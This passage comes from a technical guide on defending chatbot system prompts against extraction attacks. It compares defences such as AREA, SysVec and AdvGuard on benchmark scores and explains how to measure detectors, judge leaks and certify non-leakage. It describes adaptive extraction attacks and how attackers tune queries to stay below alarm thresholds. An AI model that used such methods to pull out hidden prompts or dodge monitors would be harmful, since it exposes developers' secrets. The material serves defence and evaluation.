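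Their explanation is that the attacker's tokens match what the model is about to write slightly better, and that the softmax function, which turns matching scores into attention, magnifies small leads. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so negative scores contribute little. If $\rho$ is the share of a text's tokens with non-negative scores and $\mu$ is the mean of those scores, the ratio of attention between two texts of equal length is roughly

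$$\frac{P_{\text{adv}}}{P_{\text{def}}} \approx \frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho_{\text{def}}}\, e^{\mu_{\text{adv}} - \mu_{\text{def}}}.$$

With the averages the paper reports for successful attacks, this ratio is about 1.2 for the two Llama models and 1.6 for Mistral. Both values are above 1 but much lower than in the paper's illustration, where the instruction gets almost no attention. Averages can understate the effect because the exponential gives a few very high scores a large weight. Still, these averages don't show that softmax alone explains why the attacks succeed.

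AREA inserts a soft prompt of eight vectors directly after the defensive instruction. The instruction names an exact refusal sentence. An optimisation program then adjusts the vectors, and nothing else in the model, to minimise

$$\lambda_t L_t + \lambda_b L_b + \lambda_u L_u.$$

$L_t$ is small when the first token of the reply attends more to the instruction than to the user's query. $L_b$ is small when the model answers extraction queries with the refusal sentence. $L_u$ is small when harmless queries get the same replies as they would without the defence. The training data consisted of 200 general questions and 20 extraction queries.

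Yang and colleagues removed each term in turn on Llama-3.1. Removing $L_b$ weakened the protection more than removing $L_t$, so directly training the model to refuse may contribute at least as much as correcting its attention. Removing $L_u$ made the replies incoherent.

| Protection | Access the developer needs | Original prompt stays in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | The prompt | yes |
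| Training to refuse | The model's parameters, with permission to change them | yes |
| PromptObfuscation with tokens | The parameters during the search only | no |
| PromptObfuscation with vectors, ProxyPrompt | The parameters during the search, and a way to insert vectors | no |
| SysVec | The model's inner layers for every reply | no |
| AREA | The parameters during training, and a way to insert vectors | yes |

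The camping shop rents a closed commercial model, so it can only add instructions. It could use an open model to search for a token disguise, but a gibberish string tuned to one model may not work on another.

### LeakBench and the cost of protection

Yang and colleagues built LeakBench in 2026 to compare such protections on secrecy and usefulness. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections and, for each of three open models, 200 extraction queries drawn from security communities, earlier research and PLeak's automated search. It also includes about 5,000 harmless requests, roughly 100 per prompt, for the task that the prompt describes.

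Two scores measure leakage and two measure usability. Three are the 1-to-10 GPT-4.1 ratings used in the re-test of PromptKeeper, and the fourth measures how close a reply is in meaning to the prompt. The table shows the GPT-4.1 scores for leakage (lower is better) and usefulness (higher is better).

| Defence | Llama-2-7B: leakage | Llama-2-7B: usefulness | Llama-3.1-8B: leakage | Llama-3.1-8B: usefulness | Mistral-7B: leakage | Mistral-7B: usefulness |
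|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 4.73 | 7.29 | 6.14 | 7.64 | 5.76 | 6.64 |
| Four refinements | 5.37–6.08 | 7.11–7.63 | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 | 5.25–6.39 | 6.00–7.09 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 4.34 | 1.12 | 5.34 | not tested | not tested |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 3.98 | 1.11 | 4.36 | 1.95 | 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 | 6.53 | 1.40 | 7.13 | 2.06 | 6.27 |

Before AREA, developers had to choose between keeping an application useful and preventing leaks. Defenses that added text kept the application useful but allowed a lot of leakage, and on Llama-2 all four refinements did worse than the plain instruction. PromptObfuscation and SysVec allowed almost no leakage, but they made the application much less useful. PromptKeeper also made it much less useful.

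AREA leaked slightly more than the two disguises, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, but kept most of the usefulness. Yang and colleagues claim an average usability gain of more than 33% over them. The published scores support this, as AREA's average across the two usability measures is about 39% higher than PromptObfuscation's and 41% higher than SysVec's. AREA also needed about 9 minutes of preparation per prompt, compared with 31 to 39 for PromptObfuscation and 12 to 30 for SysVec.

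The same researchers built LeakBench and AREA, and they probably put PromptObfuscation, a competing defence, at a disadvantage by preparing it with TruthfulQA's general questions. Pape and colleagues had done the same in a case study, but their prompt mainly set a style, whereas LeakBench's prompts describe tasks. A replacement prompt trained only to reproduce a code reviewer's answers to general questions is unlikely to preserve the instructions for reviewing code. Pape and colleagues say that developers can use any data that represent the expected conversations, and task-specific queries might have preserved more of the behaviour. AREA used the same general questions, but this put much less of the behaviour at risk because the original prompt was still in the context.

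Yang and colleagues also tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Four kinds of specially written query scored between 6.1 and 7.5 for leakage without a defence and at most 1.34 with AREA. In a harder test, a program kept revising its queries, and the researchers picked the best ones by comparing the replies with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between replies and prompt reached about 0.67, as high as plain instructions scored in the main test. This is a worst case, because no real attacker could select queries that way. Most of the leaks were paraphrases or general summaries, not copies.

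### How AdvGuard compares

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard and four other defences against adaptive attackers. The table gives the average and range over the eight combinations of attack program (PLeak or LeakAgent) and model. ROUGE-L, the score for words shared in the same order, has a maximum of 1.

| Defence | Whole prompt recovered | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% (74–98%) | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) |
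| Instructions around the query | 69% (37–95%) | 0.82 (0.68–0.92) |
| Output filter | 18% (9–33%) | 0.54 (0.34–0.66) |
| PromptObfuscation | 3% (1–14%) | 0.32 (0.13–0.61) |
| PromptKeeper | 1% (0–3%) | 0.24 (0.12–0.37) |
| AdvGuard | 2% (1–9%) | 0.23 (0.12–0.52) |

AdvGuard and PromptKeeper perform about equally well here, but AdvGuard is much easier to deploy because it needs only the queries. AdvGuard's weakest result was against LeakAgent on Qwen2.5, where its ROUGE-L was 0.52, compared with 0.34 for PromptKeeper.

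The results for reinforced instructions depend heavily on the attack. With the similar sandwich defence that Das and colleagues tested, at most 6% of hand-written attacks on Falcon3 succeeded. Against the automated programs, Falcon3 leaked the whole prompt in 64% and 72% of cases. The two studies define success differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

The comparison measures only leakage, so a defence that refused every query would have ranked first. PromptObfuscation and PromptKeeper both look better here than on LeakBench, which also measures their drawbacks for ordinary users. AdvGuard doesn't change the replies it allows, so its main drawback for customers is that it blocks some harmless queries, at most 3.4% in the separate detection tests.

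### Choosing a detector for the leaks that remain

A protection that reduces leaks also changes the kinds of leaks that the detectors behind it have to find. Suppose 100 extraction attempts cause 80 leaks, of which 64 are copies and 16 are paraphrases. A text comparison that catches 95% of copies and 20% of paraphrases stops 64 of the 80 leaks, a recall of 80%, and misses the other 16.

The developer then adds AREA, which cuts the leaks to 2 copies and 8 paraphrases. The same text comparison now stops only 3.5 of the 10 on average, so its recall drops to 35%. The application is still safer, because 6.5 leaks get out instead of 16. But a judge model that recognises paraphrases would now be the better detector, although real leaks would be rare among the many harmless replies it checks.

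With PromptObfuscation or SysVec, the model has no copy of the original system prompt to quote, so a canary string in that prompt would be useless. The developer still has the original and can compare replies with it in case the model states a rule in its own words.

The fixed refusal sentence from AREA's instruction could also help with detection. A developer can search the logs for such a sentence to find conversations in which the model treated a message as an extraction attempt, including some that the input classifier missed. The camping shop can do this by adding an ordinary instruction, provided the assistant would never otherwise write the sentence. The model will sometimes refuse an honest customer in those words, so the shop should read a sample of the conversations before counting them as attacks.

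## Measuring a detector

The same detector can look excellent in one test and poor in another, as PromptKeeper did on Llama-3.1. To learn how well a detector protects a particular application, a developer has to test it on that application.

### Designing a fair test

The camping shop should write down what counts as a leak before it sees any results. For its delivery rule, "Delivery dates must be at least five working days after payment" is a leak, but "Your order arrives five working days after payment" isn't. "We usually allow about a week" is harder to classify. If two employees label the same 200 replies separately, their disagreements will show where the definition is too vague. The shop should also specify whether two fragments in different replies count as one leak.

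The shop then runs its attack queries with the detectors recording but not blocking. This shows which attempts caused leaks, so the shop can calculate the input classifier's recall on all attempts and the reply check's recall on leaks. It should leave out any query that contains the secret, because the reply may have copied the secret from the query instead of the system prompt.

Attacks generated by the same program often resemble each other closely. If the shop splits them at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training queries, and the detector's recall will look better than it would against new attacks. The shop should keep whole attack families out of training, as Nayan and colleagues did for AdvGuard. It should also leave those families out when choosing the threshold, since that is also a form of training.

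The harmless queries in a test matter as much as the attacks. Nayan and colleagues mixed the same four attack families into three collections of ordinary conversations, and AdvGuard's false positive rate was 0.10% on OASST1, 1.19% on ChatAlpaca and 3.40% on WildChat. A developer who tested only on OASST1 would have underestimated the false positive rate on WildChat by a factor of 34. The shop's own logs are the best source of harmless queries, but someone has to remove the real attacks first, or each one the detector catches will count as a false alarm.

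Harmless queries about the shop's rules should be measured as a separate group. Customers ask why a tent can't arrive by Friday, whether there is a limit on discounts, or what the assistant is allowed to do. If these queries make up 2% of traffic and the detector flags 30% of them, the customers who ask them are often refused, but the overall false positive rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points.

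Testing a detector on a fixed list of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published detectors. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences which stopped ordinary injection attacks failed against its stronger queries. The tester should therefore see the replies and refusals, know how the detector works, and be free to change tactics. The test report should state how many queries the tester was allowed, because more attempts usually find more leaks.

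An evaluation should report leakage and usefulness in the same table, each measured with and without the defence. Most of the protections that Choi and colleagues tested either leaked the sensitive text or badly damaged the model's performance, and reporting only one of the two results could have made either kind look good. Delay is also part of usefulness. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average, but about 99 milliseconds or more for the slowest 1% of queries.

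### Measuring leakage with a coin flip

Choi and colleagues measured leakage without having to decide which replies count as leaks. They studied worked examples that developers put in a prompt to show a model how to do a task. In each run, there was a 50% chance that a program would replace one example with a unique marker. An auditor then saw the output and guessed whether the marker had been in the prompt.

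An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means that the output gives the marker's presence away completely. If the auditor reports the marker in a share $TPR$ of the runs that had it and a share $FPR$ of the runs that didn't, the leakage is at least

$$\max\left\{\log\frac{TPR}{FPR},\ \log\frac{1-FPR}{1-TPR}\right\}.$$

With rates of 90% and 10%, this gives $\log 9$, or about 2.2. This means, roughly, that some output is nine times as likely with the marker in the prompt as without it. The estimate ignores sampling error, so it needs many runs.

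The researchers also searched for the markers and queries that were easiest for the auditor to detect. They wanted to measure the worst case, because an average over ordinary examples can hide a rare one that leaks badly.

The shop could run the same test with a meaningless reference number in its system prompt. If the auditor may also look at refusals and response times, the test covers side channels, which a comparison of texts would miss. The test works less well for the delivery rule because that rule is supposed to change the assistant's answers, so an auditor could often tell whether it was there even if the assistant never disclosed it.

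### When attacks are rare

Nayan and colleagues used one attack for every nine harmless queries, and much published testing uses a similar mix. Attacks on a live application may be far rarer. If $\pi$ is the share of queries that are attacks, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The next table applies this to a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

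| Share of queries that are attacks | Attacks caught per million queries | False alarms per million queries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the last row, it raises 10,094 alarms per million queries, and about one in 106 is a real attack. An employee who spent two minutes on each alarm would need 336 hours to read them all.

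A stricter threshold can raise the share of alarms that are correct. To catch 95 attacks and have at least half of its alarms be correct, the detector can flag at most 95 of the 999,900 harmless queries, or about one in 10,500. Recall usually falls at such a strict threshold. If the shop allows one false alarm per 10,000 harmless queries and the detector then catches 60 attacks, about 38% of alarms are correct. If a few hundred harmless queries in a million score higher than most attacks, no threshold can catch most attacks and keep half of the alarms correct.

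The alternative is to add a second stage that examines only the flagged conversations. Suppose a larger model checks these 10,094 conversations instead of the full million, keeps 90% of the real attacks and clears 99% of the false alarms. About 86 attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms are correct, and an employee can read them all in about six hours.

The 99% must come from a test on harmless queries that the first stage flagged, since these look most like attacks. If the second stage clears only 90% of them, 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is about 8%. AdvGuard's last stage, for example, only roughly halved the false positive rate on WildChat, to 3.18%. With one attack in 10,000 queries, that rate would still produce about 31,800 false alarms per million queries.

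Establishing a very low false positive rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no alarms on $n$ harmless queries, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. AdvGuard's tests on unseen attack families had about 1,000 harmless cases each, so their zero false positives are compatible with a rate of 0.3%. To show that its rate is below one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 harmless queries with no false alarms.

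### Six ways to count the same leaks

All these calculations depend on being able to tell which replies leaked. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, compared six automated judges on 26,854 stored replies from ten model configurations. They had fine-tuned open models on fictitious 16-character access codes and trained them to refuse to disclose the codes. Because the codes were in the models' parameters, not in a system prompt, the models' leak rates are weak evidence of how often system prompts leak, but recognising a leak is much the same problem in both cases.

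Feng and Stiller had excluded another 6,344 replies because the attack program that produced them had exposed secrets in its own queries. They labelled the rest with a fixed rule, in which a program removed everything except letters and digits from each reply and searched for the complete code. The program also decoded text in base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, and searched again. By this rule, 6,426 replies (24%) were leaks.

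| Judge | Has the real code | Reports a leak when | Likely error against the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal match | yes | The code appears exactly | Under-reports, as it misses spaced-out and encoded codes |
| Normalised match | yes | The code appears once separators are gone | Under-reports, as it misses encoded codes |
| Reconstruction match | yes | The reference rule finds the code | None, since it is the same rule |
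| Keyword rule | no | A word such as "code" or "password" appears along with a long string | Over-reports invented codes, but misses codes without a keyword |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | no | Its general safety verdict is "unsafe" | Either direction |
| Qwen3-32B | no | It answers that the reply reveals or encodes the requested code | Over-reports invented codes, but misses any that come after the first 1,000 characters |

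The last column follows from how each judge works. Feng and Stiller plot each judge's leak rate divided by the reference rate for every model configuration, but they don't list a figure for each judge. A ratio above 1 means that the judge reported too many leaks overall. A judge with a ratio of 1 can still have flagged the wrong replies, because misses and false alarms can cancel out.

The keyword rule looks especially unreliable. As the paper describes it, any unbroken run of eight letters or digits counts as a long string, even in an ordinary word like "confidential". The refusal "I can't share confidential access codes" would therefore count as a leak.

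Feng and Stiller give figures for a seventh detector, which flags any reply containing a 16-character string in the format of a code. It caught every leak, because every real code has that format. But 4,974 of the 11,400 replies it flagged contained the wrong code, so its precision was 56% and it reported 1.8 times as many leaks as there were.

Its precision also ranged from 45% to 82% across the model configurations, which could distort comparisons between them. If two models each leaked in 20% of replies, the detector would report 44% for a model at the low end of that range and 24% for one at the high end. The first model would look much less safe only because it made up more codes.

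A developer can avoid this error by comparing each reply with the real secret, which an outside researcher usually can't do. The comparison is enough to tell whether a reply leaks a random code, but not whether it leaks the delivery rule, because a model can disclose a rule in many different words.

In *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for private data leaking from groups of cooperating AI agents, pattern matching raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the leaks. 82% of the detected leaks were semantic, such as paraphrases. A team that used only pattern matching would have greatly underestimated how much its agents leaked.

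### Checking the judge

A model that judges paraphrases needs a test of its own, against human readers. Raw agreement is a poor measure when leaks are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies contain a leak, a judge that never reports one agrees with a careful reader 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random, each at its usual rate. The judge that never reports a leak has $p_o = p_e = 0.98$, so its kappa is 0.

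*BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a study of privacy protection for AI agents, applied such a check to a judge from an existing benchmark. The judge had reported a leak in 18.9% of 5,508 decisions. The study sampled 120 of these decisions across both verdicts and all nine test conditions, to include enough reported leaks. Two readers labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's labels.

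The judge's kappa with the readers was about 0.51, which would mean agreement on about three in four decisions if half of the sample had been leaks. The paper therefore presents its leak rates as benchmark scores, not as measurements of what the agents disclosed. It still relies on its comparison between conditions, because the judge's errors ran in both directions and didn't favour one condition.

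Agreement among several judge models is weaker evidence, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. Three models in *AgentLeak* agreed at a kappa of 0.82 to 0.87. The main judge's threshold was based on 200 passages that one expert had labelled by hand. The shop could label a similar number of its own replies in a day or two, and should then keep some of them out of the tuning.

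### What a clean test proves

When a test finds no leaks, the detector may have stopped them all, or the test may have missed the queries that work. Feng and Stiller measured how often tests miss those queries. They used eight secrets in each of six trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, for 48 secret-model pairs. For each secret, they wrote and ran 4,096 prompts, covering every combination of eight role descriptions, eight kinds of request, eight output formats and eight forms of pressure.

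Thirty of the 48 pairs leaked at least once. The number of prompts that worked ranged from one to 722 per pair. Because the researchers had the complete results, they could calculate what a smaller test would have missed. If $w$ of $N$ prompts cause a leak and a tester picks $B$ of them at random, the chance of finding no leak is

$$\frac{\binom{N-w}{B}}{\binom{N}{B}}.$$

| Prompts that leak, out of 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts find none | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
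|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |

A test of 256 random prompts would, on average, miss every leak in about 12 of the 30 leaking pairs (41.06%). Most of these misses come from the 13 pairs in which at most seven prompts worked.

A sample with no leaks still gives an upper bound on how common leaks are. If 256 random prompts cause no leak, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than 46 of the 4,096 do, or about 1%. If 46 do, however, an attacker who tries 100 prompts at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one of them.

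One alternative to choosing prompts at random was to favour those that resembled prompts that had already caused a leak. With 256 prompts, this method typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random choice. But it missed 43% of the leaking pairs, about as many as random choice did, because it had no leaks to compare prompts with until it found the first one.

More queries find more leaks. In a separate experiment on 57 model versions, Feng and Stiller ran a search program that kept revising its prompts, using a score for how much of the secret each reply contained. It recovered 18% of the secrets within 16 queries and 49% within 256, so a report based on 16 queries would have made the models look much safer.

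Even the complete check covers only its 4,096 prompts. The search program recovered one secret from a model version that had passed when the researchers ran all of those prompts one at a time. The difference in prompts may not fully explain the different results, because the two experiments also ran the model somewhat differently.

### Why absence is hard to certify

A leak is easy to verify because anyone with the system can run the query that caused it and compare the reply with the secret. If the model chooses its words at random, they also need the random numbers it used. One successful run disproves a claim that the application never leaks.

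To prove that claim, a developer has to rule out every possible query. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ different queries of 20 tokens, so no one can test them all. An argument might rule them all out without testing each one, but Feng and Stiller show that no efficient method is likely to work for every system.

The proof uses a model that reads each query as a proposed solution to a large logic puzzle and prints the secret only if the solution is correct. Checking one solution is quick. Certifying that the model never leaks means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and no known method does this quickly for every such puzzle. In complexity theory terms, deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete and certifying its absence is co-NP-complete. Unless the classes NP and co-NP are the same, and most theorists believe they are not, some leak-free systems have no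 short proof of safety that a program could check quickly.

Random word choice makes certification even harder. A developer might accept a small risk and ask for proof that no query leaks with a probability above 1%. Calculating that probability exactly, even for a single query, can require counting an enormous number of random outcomes. Repeated sampling can show whether one suspect query exceeds the limit if its probability is clearly above or below 1%, but the developer must still check all the other queries.

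Certification becomes feasible when the developer restricts the system or the claim.

- If the application accepts only a short list of queries, such as 4,096 fixed menu choices, and always gives the same reply to each, the developer can run them all.
- Feng and Stiller give an efficient method for a very simple kind of model. Each part of it may look only at a few neighbouring tokens until one final step combines the whole input, and it must choose between two outputs without randomness. With a second step that combines the whole input, the problem is hard again.
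- If all the randomness is in one final draw from a table of probabilities, the developer no longer has to count random outcomes. Certifying every query is still hard in general.
- A trusted output filter can replace every reply that meets its definition of a leak with a fixed safe one. No reply that meets the definition can then reach the user, whatever the query.

Only the last of these is much use to the camping shop. A filter can guarantee that a particular canary string never appears in a reply in its original form, if it checks the whole reply before the customer sees any of it. The guarantee doesn't cover encodings the filter can't read, fragments spread over several replies, or what an attacker learns from the replacement.

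These results concern the hardest cases. They show that no general method is likely to certify all models efficiently, but they don't rule out certifying a particular commercial model. However, the efficient method doesn't cover large language models, because they combine information from the whole input in many layers.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. Feng and Stiller found that even the way a computer schedules its work can change the result. They ran the same models on the same prompts, first in groups of eight and then one at a time. Of the 2,658 cases that leaked in either run, 342 (13%) leaked in only one. One of the 48 pairs changed from leaking to safe. Repeating the one-at-a-time run in the same order reproduced every reply.

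A model provider could make this kind of change without telling its customers, so the shop needs a schedule that covers both its own changes and those it may not hear about.

| Occasion | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a known change in how the provider runs it | All attacks and harmless queries, with and without the detectors |
| Edit to the system prompt | The list of protected text, any threshold that depends on the prompt, and innocent questions about the rules |
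| New tool or source of documents | Attacks hidden in documents and tool output, and leaks in what the model sends to its tools |
| New detector version or threshold | All attacks and harmless queries, including the attack families held out of training |
| Every day, even without a known change | A few hundred stored attack queries and leaking replies |
| Every three months | New attack families and a tester who is free to adapt |

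The daily test takes little compute because the shop can run its input classifier on stored queries and its text comparison on stored replies, without using the chat model. Both normally give the same result for the same input, so any change in the results means that something in the system has changed. The test intervals are a matter of judgement, and an application with more valuable secrets or more frequent updates should be tested more often.

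### Signs of failure in live logs

The total number of alarms doesn't reliably show whether the detector still works. In the example with one attack in 10,000 queries, the detector raises 10,094 alarms per million queries. If it stopped catching attacks altogether, it would still raise 9,999, a drop of less than 1%. The shop should instead track the number of attacks its staff have confirmed. A sudden change in total alarms is still worth investigating, since it may mean the detector has crashed or customers have started asking different questions.

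Reading a random sample of the conversations that passed won't help much either. The detector misses five attacks per million queries, so only about one in 200 samples of 1,000 would contain a missed attack. Staff will find more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold. The shop can also send its own test attacks through the live chat window at irregular times and check that each one raises an alarm.

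Several other patterns suggest that attacks are getting through:

- The reply check fires more often on conversations that the input classifier passed.
- One user's queries repeatedly score just below the threshold, as they would if someone were adjusting the wording to avoid an alarm.
- A user suggests one number after another and stops after a refusal.
- More messages arrive in a language or encoding that the test didn't include.

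False alarms also show up in customer behavior, because honest customers who get a refusal often rephrase the question, ask for a human or leave. If more customers do this after the shop changes its threshold, the new setting is probably too strict, even if the false positive rate looked acceptable in the test.
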